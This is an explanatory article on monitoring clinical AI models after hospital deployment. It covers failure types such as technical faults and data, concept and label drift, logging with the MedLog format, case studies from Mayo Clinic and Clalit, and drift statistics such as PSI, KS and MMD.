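# Monitoring Clinical AI After Deployment and Routing Anomaly Reports to Engineers and Clinicians

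## What clinical AI monitoring is and how a deployed model can fail

Clinical AI monitoring means continually checking an AI model after a hospital has started using it with patients. It covers the model's input data, its predictions, how often those predictions are right, and what clinicians do with them. Some models read scans, others draft clinical notes, and many are risk models, which use vital signs, laboratory results and history from the electronic health record to estimate the probability that something will go wrong. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI inside their record systems in 2024, and that about nine in ten of those used it to predict the course or risks of inpatients.

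A risk model runs in the background. When a patient's score passes a threshold, software sends a nurse or doctor a clinical alert, which is a message about that patient. The monitoring system sends monitoring alarms, which are messages about the model, such as that it has stopped receiving laboratory data or is flagging twice as many patients as last month.

### An invented deterioration model

Suppose a hospital runs a model that predicts which inpatients will deteriorate. It scores 10,000 admissions and flags 1,000 of them. Without treatment, 300 of the flagged patients and 90 of the unflagged patients would deteriorate.

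| | Would deteriorate if untreated | Would not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |
| Total | 390 | 9,610 | 10,000 |

Three measures come straight out of the table:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients who would deteriorate that the model flags: 300 / 390, or 77%.
- Specificity is the share of the other patients that it leaves alone: 8,910 / 9,610, or 93%.
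- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome: 300 / 1,000, or 30%.

Ward nurses feel the last of these most directly, because seven in ten clinical alerts are for patients who would have been fine.

All three depend on where the hospital sets the threshold. Discrimination and calibration describe the scores themselves. Discrimination is how well the scores rank patients. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scores have an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match how often outcomes occur. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients scored at 20% should deteriorate.

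A model's calibration can change while its discrimination stays the same. For example, halving every score leaves the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. But it also halves every stated risk, so a fixed threshold will flag fewer patients.

The table includes the words "if untreated" because treatment can change a patient's outcome. Clinicians treat flagged patients, and some of the 300 recover because of it, so the hospital's records make correct warnings look like false ones. The recorded outcome or expert judgement that decides whether a prediction was right is called the label, and here treatment has changed it.

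### Why approval and a launch test settle less than they seem to

Regulators often approve AI devices with little evidence about patient outcomes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved 1,357 AI devices by December 2025. The analysis *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* linked only 34 of them to registered prospective trials, and only three had evaluated outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

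A test at launch is better evidence because it uses the hospital's own patients and data feeds. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports a test of a commercial model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at several US health systems. The test used real-time data from the period immediately after each site switched the model on. Even a test this realistic measures the model's performance only during the test period.

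A deployed model can fail because it relies on correlations between patient variables and outcomes that hold while patients and practice resemble the training data (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*). Hospitals constantly change their tests, forms, drugs and scanners, usually without considering the effect on the model.

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four anonymised systems deployed in one large healthcare organisation while their models and thresholds stayed unchanged. None of the four consistently maintained its validation performance. Calibration often worsened before discrimination did, and changes in the availability and timing of data tracked the decline more closely than changes in the patient population. The sample is small and comes from a single organisation, and Kopanitsa excluded any system that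 its owners had retrained, so the result concerns models left unchanged.

*Prospective validation and real-time implementation* describes a model for predicting death after surgery that lost only a modest amount of discrimination in live use. So performance decay is common but not inevitable, and a test at launch does not show how much a given model will decay.

### Four kinds of failure

An anomaly is a departure from a model's expected behaviour, inputs or use that is large enough to need an explanation. Most anomalies are caused by a technical fault, data drift, concept drift or a change in how clinicians use the model, and each cause needs a different repair.

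In a technical fault, something around the model breaks. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of 17 imaging algorithms that Mayo Clinic built for itself. One of them, a tractography algorithm, processes magnetic resonance scans, which software selects by the description in the image file. When that description changed, the scans no longer matched the selection rule, and the algorithm's weekly runs dropped to zero.

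Data drift is a lasting change in the distribution of the inputs a model receives. The US Veterans Health Administration uses a model to score more than 5 million patients on their risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores for 2016 to 2020 with the original coefficients. They found no significant drift from 2016 to 2018, but 19 inputs had shifted markedly by 2020, including outpatient visits, telehealth use, hospital stays and some laboratory values. Most of the change coincided with the pandemic. Among patients in the top tenth of risk, positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false positives.

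Over the same period, the outcome also became rarer, falling from 3.8% of patients to 3.0%. The system always flags the top tenth of patients, and it caught about 48% of the cases at both ends of the period. With the outcome at 3.0%, those figures give a positive predictive value of about 14.4%, almost exactly what Kolla and colleagues measured. When they rebuilt the model without the inputs they had linked to the drift, performance fell just as far. The input drift was real, but it probably explains little of the loss. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, call a change in how common the outcome is "label shift".

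Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome. Feng and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model predicts blood pressure partly from a patient's medication history. The hospital then adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure, so the same history now leads to a different blood pressure. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives a real example involving models that predict how many patients a hospital will have. During the pandemic, people with milder illness stayed away and admissions shifted sharply towards high-risk patients, so earlier patterns became misleading.

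*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a similar failure. Researchers trained a model on emergency triage data from 2016 and 2017 and ran it over the period from 2018 to 2023. Its AUROC was 0.860 in training and averaged 0.875 afterwards, but its average daily error in predicting beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Performance deteriorated mostly between 2020 and 2022. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have missed the rising error, as with the halved scores above.

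Under Dolin and colleagues' strict definition, concept drift leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, but during the pandemic that distribution changed too. Real episodes tend to be mixtures of different kinds of drift, and the labels are most useful as a list of things to check.

Sometimes the way people use a model changes while the model and its data are fine. At Mayo, radiologists accept, reject or send back certain results in an image viewer. One week, they took far more of these actions than usual on results from an algorithm that measures body composition. Cook and colleagues traced much of the jump to one new user, who wanted the results of a kidney stone algorithm but was misled by the way the viewer listed results and was handling the body composition ones as well. The mistake mattered because these actions allow information into the patient's record. Retraining the model would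 not have helped. The team explained the viewer to the user and improved its training material for users.

### Drift and volatility

Hospital data often changes without any fault or drift. Data volatility is short-term variation, such as weekly or seasonal swings, that need not signal lasting change. Because flu is more common in winter, a model that flags more patients in January than in July may be working correctly.

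Weekly counts vary by chance even without seasonal effects. If the invented hospital takes a year to admit its 10,000 patients, the model flags about 19 a week, and chance alone will put most weeks between 11 and 27. One week at 27 therefore means little, but three months at that level would suggest a cause other than chance.

Performance measures also fluctuate. The review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose AUROC stayed near 0.70 over the 19 weeks after launch but varied from 0.66 to 0.74 between quarters of that period. Someone who compared only the best quarter with the worst would have reported a serious decline.

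The choice of baseline, the period or dataset against which a hospital compares current behaviour, therefore matters a great deal. Feng and colleagues borrow from industrial quality control the distinction between common-cause variation, the predictable scatter of a stable system, and special-cause variation, an unexpected change in the system. A control chart separates the two by plotting a measure over time with limits around its ordinary range. For seasonal data, Feng and colleagues suggest modelling the expected value for the time of year and charting the difference from it.

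### From record to response

Monitoring has five steps: recording, comparing, raising an alarm, routing it, and responding. The tractography fault at Mayo involved all five. Software recorded every run, and a control chart compared each week's count with limits based on earlier years. A count of zero stood out on the chart and in a weekly email of run counts. The team took the problem to the scanner technologists, who identified the changed description. Staff then ran the algorithm on request until engineers corrected the rule.

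Routing is the set of rules for who receives an anomaly report, how fast and with what content. At Mayo, the people who noticed the fault had to ask somebody else what had caused it, which is typical. A hospital therefore needs two named people for each model. The technical owner is the engineer or data scientist who must investigate the model's technical behaviour, and the clinical owner is the clinician who must judge what an anomaly means for patients and for use of the model. If the deterioration model's positive predictive value fell from 30% to 15%, the technical owner could find out whether a laboratory feed had failed, while the clinical owner judged whether nurses should keep acting on the clinical alerts.

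The wider activity is called algorithmovigilance, a term proposed in *JAMA Network Open* in 2021 by Peter Embí, now head of biomedical informatics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. He modeled it on pharmacovigilance, the surveillance of medicines after they go on sale. His presentation to a US government advisory committee, *Enabling Effectiveness, Safety, and Equity via Algorithmovigilance* (Embí, 2024), defines the term as the methods and activities for evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of algorithms in health care.

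*Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) compares monitoring clinical AI with monitoring drug safety. Drug trials before approval generally enrol no more than 3,000 people and leave out many patients with other illnesses, so rare harms emerge only in wide use. Drug safety specialists also test for causes, for instance by stopping the drug to see whether the reaction goes away, but Balendran and colleagues find that AI monitoring focuses more on detecting deviations than on understanding and correcting them. The analogy is limited because a model's inputs, unlike a tablet's composition, vary with each hospital's scanners, codes and habits, so reports pooled from elsewhere cannot replace a local check.

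### How common monitoring is

Chang and colleagues, using American Hospital Association survey data, show that 58% of 1,587 hospitals that used predictive AI checked all or most of their models after implementation. Another 20% checked some or a few, for a total of 79% after rounding. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which used the same survey, reports that 58.1% of hospitals conducted post-implementation evaluation and monitoring in 2024, and the *Framework* review repeats this as a share of US hospitals in general. Both omit that the figure covers only hospitals that used predictive AI.

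*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports a lower figure because it also counts hospitals whose models are outside the record system. Of the 1,752 hospitals it counted, 53.3% monitored most or all of their models.

If anything, these figures overstate how much hospitals monitor their AI. About half of hospitals answered the survey, and although both teams weighted the answers to correct for this, the answers were self-reported. The question combined evaluation and monitoring, so a hospital that had checked a model once, some months after launch, could answer yes. Of the hospitals using predictive AI, 18% answered that they did not know, although the survey was meant for whoever knew most about the hospital's information technology. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 study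 of radiology AI, describes monitoring in practice as frequently manual, reactive and ad hoc. The American Hospital Association (2026) still asks about AI in its latest survey, but the 2024 answers are the newest published on monitoring.

Dolin and colleagues cite the usual figure for manufacturers, which is that 9% of FDA-registered AI tools have a post-deployment surveillance plan. The figure comes from a review of public FDA documents for 692 devices approved up to 2023. The documents for 62 of those devices included a prospective study for post-market surveillance. Such a study is narrower than a plan, and a manufacturer may also have a plan that the public documents leave out, so 9% is closer to a minimum. The figure also doesn't measure what hospitals do with a device after they buy it.

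## Recording the model's activity and catching technical faults

A hospital can investigate a prediction only if it saved enough data at the time to reconstruct it. Suppose the hypothetical deterioration model sends no clinical alert and the patient collapses. The health record shows the patient's current laboratory results, but some may have arrived after the model ran, and the laboratory may have corrected others since. An engineer needs the exact inputs the model received, the model version, the score and the time of the prediction. When the model does send a clinical alert, the hospital also needs to know who received it, what they did and what happened to the patient.

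The recorded model version has to cover more than the model file. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists preprocessing code, thresholds, data interfaces and software dependencies among the things that can change the output a user sees. It recommends locking a version for every clinical release and recording the data and dependencies behind it.

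### The MedLog record

Hospitals have no widely adopted format for recording a clinical AI model's activity. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) propose one called MedLog, modeled on syslog, the protocol computers use to send event messages to a central server. Each MedLog record describes one run of a model and has nine fields.

| Field | Contents | Example for the invented deterioration model |
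|---|---|---|
| Header | Event identifier, server, MedLog version, time of the run, time the software fetched the inputs | Run 48213 at 03:10, inputs fetched at 03:09 |
| Model instance | Model and version, with references to documents on its design and training data | Version 2.1 |
| User identity | The process that called the model and, where possible, the person behind it | Hourly scheduled job |
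| Target identity | The patient, insurance claim or other subject of the output | Patient's pseudonymous number |
| Inputs | The data or prompt, or a pointer to large files such as scans | Lactate 36 mg/dL, pulse 118 and so on |
| Internal artifacts (optional) | Material from inside the run, such as confidence estimates or retrieved documents | Contribution of each input to the score |
| Outputs | What the model produced for its users, including any risk level that triggers a review | Score 0.34, clinical alert to ward nurse |
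| Outcomes | Later actions and results, where the hospital can link them | Doctor called at 03:25, intensive care at 09:40 |
| User feedback | Ratings or comments | "Useful" |

At the start of each run, the software sends a message with the record's first five fields, and later messages use the same event identifier to add the rest. A run that crashes therefore still leaves a record, with inputs but no output. Outcomes can take days to arrive. In Kopanitsa's study, they typically took 24 to 72 hours for the deterioration model and 3 to 14 days for the sepsis model. Noori and colleagues also recommend writing the log separately from the prediction, so that a slow log server can't delay a clinical alert.

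Outcomes are the hardest field to fill. One of the four MedLog pilots followed BEACON, a model that predicts circulatory and respiratory failure in an intensive care unit in Bern. Clinicians ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of its clinical alerts for circulatory failure, against 60% in comparison periods. The alerts may have prompted the extra tests, or the doctors may have noticed the same deterioration independently. MedLog therefore lets hospitals record how strongly a prediction is linked to an outcome.

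The pilots also differed in when they created a record. BEACON recalculated its scores every five minutes, which produced 223,840 records for 212 patients, or an average of more than 1,000 each. In Ho Chi Minh City, software created a record for a tetanus model only when the predicted probability passed 50%. The resulting 3,406 records leave out every low score, so they can't be used to calculate how often the model missed a deterioration. A hospital that wants to measure sensitivity has to log the unflagged patients too.

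### Storage cost and privacy

Noori and colleagues expect MedLog to need gigabytes to terabytes of storage a day per hospital. For comparison, Mayo Clinic's Control Tower, a model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care, uses 126 inputs and runs about 80,000 times a day, according to *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*. Its patient data takes up gigabytes a day, while the daily summary statistics take almost no space.

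Under MedLog, a hospital keeps compact records routinely and detailed traces selectively. It might save full traces during a pilot or after an update, then only for a sample of runs or for runs that look risky. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that saving only the risky-looking runs favours cases somebody already considers unusual and can miss slow failures. Also saving a random sample would reduce that problem.

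The records contain identifiable health data and traces of clinicians' behaviour, so they need the same protection as the health record, including encryption and role-based access. However, practitioners interviewed for *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) found that privacy and security requirements sometimes made prediction monitoring and audit trails infeasible.

Pointers help with both storage and privacy, since the log holds a reference to the data instead of a second copy. The Bern team used pointers to cells in its database. Pointers are only safe if the database keeps earlier values. If it overwrites them, the pointer leads to the corrected value once a laboratory fixes a wrong result, and the evidence of what the model received is lost.

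### Checks that need no statistics

Software can catch many technical faults by comparing the record with a fixed rule. The simplest rule is that the model should have run. Control Tower's monitoring platform plots the number of runs each day, and a day with no runs suggests a fault in the data pipeline or the model's environment.

The *Considerations* article also includes a log of 14 entries from August 2019 to May 2023. Most describe crashes, timeouts or delays. In one, every message failed between 1:45 and 6:00 a.m. while a database refreshed. In others, a server rebooted without warning to the team, and an unintended change to a data structure caused model errors. The team compiled the log from emails as a convenience sample, so it can't be used to estimate a fault rate, but many of the logged problems came from ordinary hospital IT.

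Missing inputs are also easy to check. One practitioner in *It Comes in Notebooks* had automated messages sent to engineers whenever a production feed lacked data. Delayed inputs are harder to detect because an old value can still look valid. In Bern, Noori and colleagues examined records from the eight hours before a circulatory failure. BEACON's average predicted risk was 0.18 when the latest lactate result was under two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly used recent testing as a sign that doctors were worried. An earlier offline test had found only a minor effect, but it had excluded time points with missing measurements.

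If a laboratory feed broke, every patient's results would become outdated, which could lower scores across a ward. An age limit on each input would catch this if the log includes the time each sample was taken. MedLog's header requires only the time of the run and the time the software fetched the inputs. The Bern team also stored the age of each laboratory result.

Changed codes can be just as hard to notice. Control Tower used results from troponin, a blood test for heart damage. When Mayo adopted a new laboratory code for the test, the model didn't recognise it, and troponin testing appeared to decline gradually. The team traced the decline to the new code and linked it to the old input. Checking incoming codes against a list of known ones would have exposed the problem at the first result.

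*From Raw Hospital Records to an AI-Ready Surveillance Dataset* describes a pipeline at a Chinese district hospital. The pipeline stops with an error when it finds an unknown column heading or value, keeps the raw text of patients' risk factors, and checks each month that the output has as many rows as the input. The row check caught two bugs during development. Stopping this pipeline does little harm because it prepares research data. For a model in use on a ward, it may be better to raise a monitoring alarm and mark the affected scores as unreliable.

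Counts can also reveal failed transfers and cases sent to the wrong model. The hospital compares the number of eligible cases with the number the model received and the number of results that reached the clinician. The count of eligible cases has to come from outside the routing software. In the tractography fault at Mayo, the selection rule matched no scans and the algorithm never ran, so the two counts would have matched at zero. The number of orders is an independent but rough count. Cook and colleagues found that an ordered algorithm doesn't run if the radiologist selects the wrong scan protocol. The log needs its own count because monitoring systems can also lose data, as happened in the FAMOS study.

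### Six months of wrong laboratory results

*Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) quotes a computer scientist who had worked in a medical institution's IT department. The laboratory system there generated wrong results for six months, and nobody noticed until a researcher remarked that the data didn't make sense. The interviewee did not explain the cause or mention an AI model that used the results, but such a model could have produced wrong outputs throughout that time.

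Suppose the hypothetical deterioration model uses lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, and its developers built it for values in mg/dL. The laboratory then installs a new analyser that reports in mmol/L, so a dangerous result of 36 mg/dL arrives as 4. The software reads this as 4 mg/dL, near the bottom of the normal range, so a rule that rejects impossible values lets it through. The model then calculates a score that looks ordinary but is too low.

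If the error pushes one in five flagged patients below the threshold, clinical alerts fall from about 19 a week to 15. That drop is within the normal weekly variation, so no single week would look odd. Over six months, about 100 patients would lose their clinical alert, and if they resemble the other flagged patients, 30 of them would deteriorate without treatment. Comparing the unit in each message with the unit the model requires would catch the fault on the first result.

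*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of models that predict deaths in intensive care, describes defects in its research software that produced no error messages. The researchers had linked two laboratory variables to the wrong source identifiers. Their software also filled in missing values differently in training and in use, which changed the AUROC on one external dataset by 0.13.

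Checks on codes and units miss a change that leaves both the same, such as when a new test kit gradually shifted one blood value at Clalit Health Services in Israel. Detecting such a change requires a statistical comparison.

### Mayo Clinic's experience with 17 algorithms

The Mayo radiology team began monitoring in earnest in spring 2024. Before then, radiologists often had to tell the team that results were missing. The team's 17 algorithms now run more than 10,000 times a week in total. Cook and colleagues describe checks at three intervals.

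Every day, software emails IT staff about technical failures and high memory use, and people who review the outputs file tickets about errors. Every week, the team looks at run counts, failures, scan settings and patient demographics, with a warning for anything new, such as an unfamiliar scanner model. Every year, the team reviews each algorithm in full, compares failed scans with successful ones, and asks users for feedback.

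The automated daily check covers only technical failures, in which the software produces no output. If the software finishes but outlines the wrong part of the image, a person has to notice the error.

Weekly counts revealed the tractography fault and a second routing fault, which affected an algorithm that outlines the prostate for radiotherapy planning. The scanners were still producing suitable scans, but a change in technical architecture had stopped them from reaching the algorithm. The team retired the algorithm because an alternative model was already in use elsewhere. Through the weekly check, the team also found the user who was handling body composition results by mistake.

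The hardest fault to diagnose involved an algorithm that outlines arteries in the brain and neck. When it failed, specialists drew the outlines from scratch, and their median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44. Each ticket looked like a separate problem until the 2024 annual review showed that many failures came from new photon-counting CT scanners, which often produce large images with thin slices. Some of these runs lasted more than an hour before failing, longer than doing the work by hand.

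The team stopped sending the algorithm any scans with images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or slices thinner than 0.5 mm, and started work on a new model. This removed the delays, but those scans no longer got an AI outline. A hospital that makes this kind of fix should count the excluded cases, or a falling failure rate will overstate the improvement.

Cook and colleagues present these four problems as examples and don't give an overall fault rate. Counts also reveal faults sooner in algorithms that run more often. Tractography averages 29 runs a week, so a week with none is clearly abnormal. Another algorithm averages three. If its cases arrive at random, about one week in 20 will have none by chance, so a monthly count would be more useful.

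### Local, central and federated storage

A hospital that stores its records locally can start without anyone else's agreement, and its investigators can open individual cases. But it may have too few patients to recognise a rare failure, as in the tetanus pilot, which had 15.

With central storage, many hospitals send de-identified records to a shared database, much as drug safety agencies pool reports of side effects. Analysts can then see whether the same model is failing in several places. But a breach could expose data from all the hospitals, and de-identification may remove the dates or notes an investigator needs.

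Federated storage keeps each hospital's records on site. Every hospital runs the same calculation and shares only the result, so the central team can spot a hospital with unusual results but has to ask local staff to find out why. For most hospitals, it makes sense to keep full records locally and share summaries, as Noori and colleagues also suggest.

Hospitals can be compared only if they fill in the fields the same way. General logging standards are being drafted. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists an international one, ISO/IEC 24970, as a final draft, and VDE, a German technology association, describes a draft European standard that covers logging for monitoring after launch.

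### Choosing a baseline and keeping records long enough

No single baseline suits every fault. Control Tower's platform compares data from the last two weeks with the training data, which reveals slow changes since development. But training data can be years old and may already differ from current data on the first day of deployment. BEACON's developers trained it on patients admitted up to 2018, and the hospital changed its data system in 2024, so they tested it on data from the new system and ran it silently for a short time before release. Data from a silent period like this make a good baseline if staff have checked them for faults.

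A recent baseline is better at revealing sudden breaks, but a fault that lasts becomes part of the baseline. If a hospital compares each fortnight with the one before, a six-month laboratory fault stands out only at the start. A running average can also hide a change. At Mayo, the artery algorithm's monthly failure rate climbed through much of 2024 while its running average stayed below 5%.

A baseline also has to be long enough to show ordinary variation. The Bern team tracked the gap in AUROC between men and women, but estimated its normal variation from two 18-day periods, which are too few to set a reliable warning limit. The gap later crossed the limit briefly, which the team attributed to small patient numbers.

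A practical approach is to keep a fixed baseline and a recent one, and to change the fixed one only by a recorded decision. Cook and colleagues base their limits for run counts on data from before the current calendar year. They base their limits for scan settings on the development data, and update those limits once an algorithm has performed adequately with new settings.

A hospital needs to keep its records long enough to make these comparisons. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to keep records for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act shows the same minimum for providers, who must also choose a period that suits the system's purpose. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these duties apply to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

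If the hospital had deleted its logs after six months, it would have had no normal results left for comparison by the time the researcher noticed the laboratory fault. For the deterioration model, a year of normal records would cover the seasons, another six months would cover a fault of that length, and a few more days would allow for late outcomes. The hospital would therefore keep compact records of every run for roughly 18 months, summaries for longer, and detailed traces for less time. It also needs to keep each old model version for as long as the records that refer to it, so that engineers can rerun the predictions.

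## Detecting changes in inputs and outputs before outcomes are known

Blood results at Clalit Health Services shifted after a change of test kit. Clalit uses a model to predict which chronically ill patients will need hospital care within a year. Nobody can fully check a score from March until the following March, so a fault could distort a year of scores before anyone noticed it in the outcomes.

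Labels can also be expensive. To check an X-ray model, a hospital may have to pay radiologists to reread images. Software can extract labels from radiology reports more cheaply, but Kore, Bavil and colleagues (2024) warn in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* that the change affecting the model may also affect that software.

A model's inputs and outputs are available as soon as it runs, so hospitals can compare recent ones with a baseline and investigate large differences. The comparison can't measure the model's accuracy, but it can show that conditions have changed since someone last measured it.

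### Three measures of change

The population stability index (PSI) compares the shares of patients in several groups, such as age bands:

PSI = Σ (cᵢ − bᵢ) × ln(cᵢ / bᵢ)

Here bᵢ is group i's share of the baseline, cᵢ is its current share, and ln is the natural logarithm. If a group's share grows, both factors are positive, and if it shrinks, both are negative. Every change therefore adds to the total, and the index is zero only when all the shares match.

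Suppose the patients of the invented deterioration model get older:

| Age | Baseline | Current | Difference | ln(current / baseline) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| 65 to 79 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 and over | 20% | 30% | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.063 |

Two groups moved by ten percentage points, but the oldest contributes almost twice as much as the youngest because its relative change was larger.

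Analysts usually treat an index below 0.1 as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate change, and anything higher as a major one. These cut-offs are rules of thumb from credit scoring, where lenders use the index to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people in their original data. The cut-offs have no established link to patient harm. In the example, the index is 0.063, which counts as stable even though the share of patients aged 80 and over has risen by half.

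The cut-offs also ignore sample size. When nothing has changed, the index averages roughly (number of groups minus one) × (1 / baseline size + 1 / current size). With a baseline of 10,000 patients and a current sample of 50, chance alone would push the three-group index above 0.063 about one time in five. With ten groups, the index would average about 0.18, which the cut-offs classify as a "moderate change". In a month with 830 admissions, chance would almost never push the three-group index to 0.063. A hospital would do better to calculate how much its own index varies in stable periods.

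The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no groups. For every value x, it compares the share of results at or below x in the baseline, F_b(x), with the share in the current data, F_c(x). The statistic is the largest gap:

D = max |F_b(x) − F_c(x)|

If 60% of lactate results used to be at or below 15 mg/dL and 45% are now, D is at least 0.15. The test also produces a p-value, the probability of a D at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same distribution.

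With a baseline of 10,000 patients and the usual 5% significance level, the gap (D) would have to reach about 0.10 to be significant in one week's 192 admissions, but only 0.02 in a full year's admissions. With the more than 5 million patients in the Veterans Health Administration's model, a gap of 0.001 would be enough. Statistical significance is therefore a poor guide to importance in a large system, and analysts should look at D as well as the p-value.

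The KS test handles one numerical input at a time. For categorical inputs such as sex or hospital unit, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes the chi-square test, which compares how often each category occurs.

Testing inputs separately can miss a change in how they fit together. Suppose a software fault attaches blood pressures to the wrong patients. The overall distribution of blood pressure stays the same, and so does the distribution of pulse, but the combinations no longer make sense. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this because it compares whole patients:

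MMD² = average k(b, b′) + average k(c, c′) − 2 × average k(b, c)

Here, b and b′ are two baseline patients, c and c′ are two current patients, and k measures how similar two patients are. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical patients and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, with σ controlling how fast it falls. If the two periods have the same distribution, patients from different periods resemble each other as much as patients from the same period do, and the terms cancel out. If the distributions differ, the result is above zero.

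MMD has no natural scale, so analysts usually judge it with a permutation test. They pool the patients, repeatedly split them at random into two groups, and recalculate MMD each time. If few random splits produce a value as large as the one from the original groups, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

All three measures also work on outputs. The hospital could compare this month's risk scores with the baseline scores. It would then have one distribution to check instead of dozens, and changes in inputs the model barely uses would have little effect on the result. But two input changes can cancel each other out in the score. A shift in scores may also reflect a real change in risk, for example when sicker patients arrive.

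### Turning images into numbers

Comparing X-rays pixel by pixel isn't useful because each image has too many pixels, and moving the patient slightly changes most of them. Kore and colleagues first reduced each image to a short list of numerical features, using two methods.

The researchers converted each image into a list of numbers in two ways. One used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress an image, here into 512 numbers, and then rebuild it from the compressed version. The other used the diagnostic model's 14 predicted probabilities, one for each finding. The researchers then used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare images from two periods, using each type of list separately or both joined. Unlike the 14 probabilities, the 512 numbers can reflect changes in the image that don't affect the diagnostic model's output.

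### Separating drift from volatility

A difference from the baseline may only reflect the time of day or year. In the tetanus pilot in Ho Chi Minh City, Noori and colleagues found that 39.8% of clinical alerts at night had a predicted probability of at least 90%, compared with 14.6% during the day. The share was 21.4% on weekdays and 13.2% at weekends. They suggest that daytime nursing and treatment make patients' signals more variable. A system that compared each night with the preceding daytime could report drift every night.

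Comparing nights with nights and Mondays with Mondays avoids this. So does using windows of whole weeks, in which every weekday counts equally. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used a rolling 14-day window for a model that predicts deaths in seven Toronto hospitals, partly because the average stay was just under two weeks.

To account for seasonal changes, the baseline needs to go back at least a year, so that each month can be compared with the same month a year earlier. Suppose the age split in the worked example is usually 50/30/20% in July and 40/30/30% in January, because more frail people fall ill in winter. Comparing January with July gives an index of 0.063, but comparing it with the previous January gives zero. If this January's split is instead 30/30/40%, the index against last January is 0.058, a change that the usual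 winter pattern doesn't explain.

The hospital should then repeat the comparison in February and March to see whether the proportion of older patients falls, as it would after a bad flu season, or stays high, as it would if a new care home had opened nearby. If the records go back far enough, it is better to compare with several earlier Januaries than with one, because a single year may be unusual, as 2021 was during the pandemic.

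A window that is too long can also hide a shift. Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they looked at the pandemic period as a whole, but with 14-day windows they found one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

Volatility can still worsen a model's predictions. Noori and colleagues also followed a model that predicts missed appointments at Mount Sinai in New York. During severe weather, the share of missed appointments rose by an average of 5.5 percentage points, and the model's AUROC fell by as much as 0.084 from its usual 0.646. Staff could rely less on the predictions until the weather improved, but retraining the model after each storm would make little sense.

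### The new test kit at Clalit

Clalit's model uses 48 inputs to decide which patients nurses should follow up first. One is the patient's latest result for lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged cells release into the blood. The developers trained the model on data from January 2018 to January 2019.

In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring system detected a shift in the LDH values. Investigators traced it to a new test kit that the organisation had started using in March 2023. The distribution had been stable until then, and it kept moving away from the old one over the next 18 months, whereas a seasonal swing would have reversed. The change was probably gradual because the model uses each patient's latest result, which may come from the old kit until the patient is tested again.

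Noori and colleagues then simulated the effect by running the model every three months, with and without a correction for the new kit. By 18 months, the shift would have changed the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one percentage point for about 1%. The simulation did not measure whether nurses would have contacted different patients.

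In this case, input monitoring detected a real change within months, well before a full year of outcomes was available, and investigators found a specific, correctable cause. The same shift in an input with more influence on the score could have done much more damage.

### Chest X-rays during the pandemic

Kore and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. When COVID-19 arrived, a new pattern of lung damage became common and people with other illnesses stayed away from hospitals. Radiologists could easily see the difference. The combined drift measure also detected it, after some delay, while the model's average AUROC across 14 findings hardly changed.

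The stable AUROC doesn't prove that the model remained safe. The labelling scheme for the 14 findings predates COVID-19, so the AUROC could not show whether the model was useful for recognising the new disease. Averages also hid larger changes in the scores for some findings. The overall scores changed by less than 3% when the researchers artificially increased the share of patients from one hospital site.

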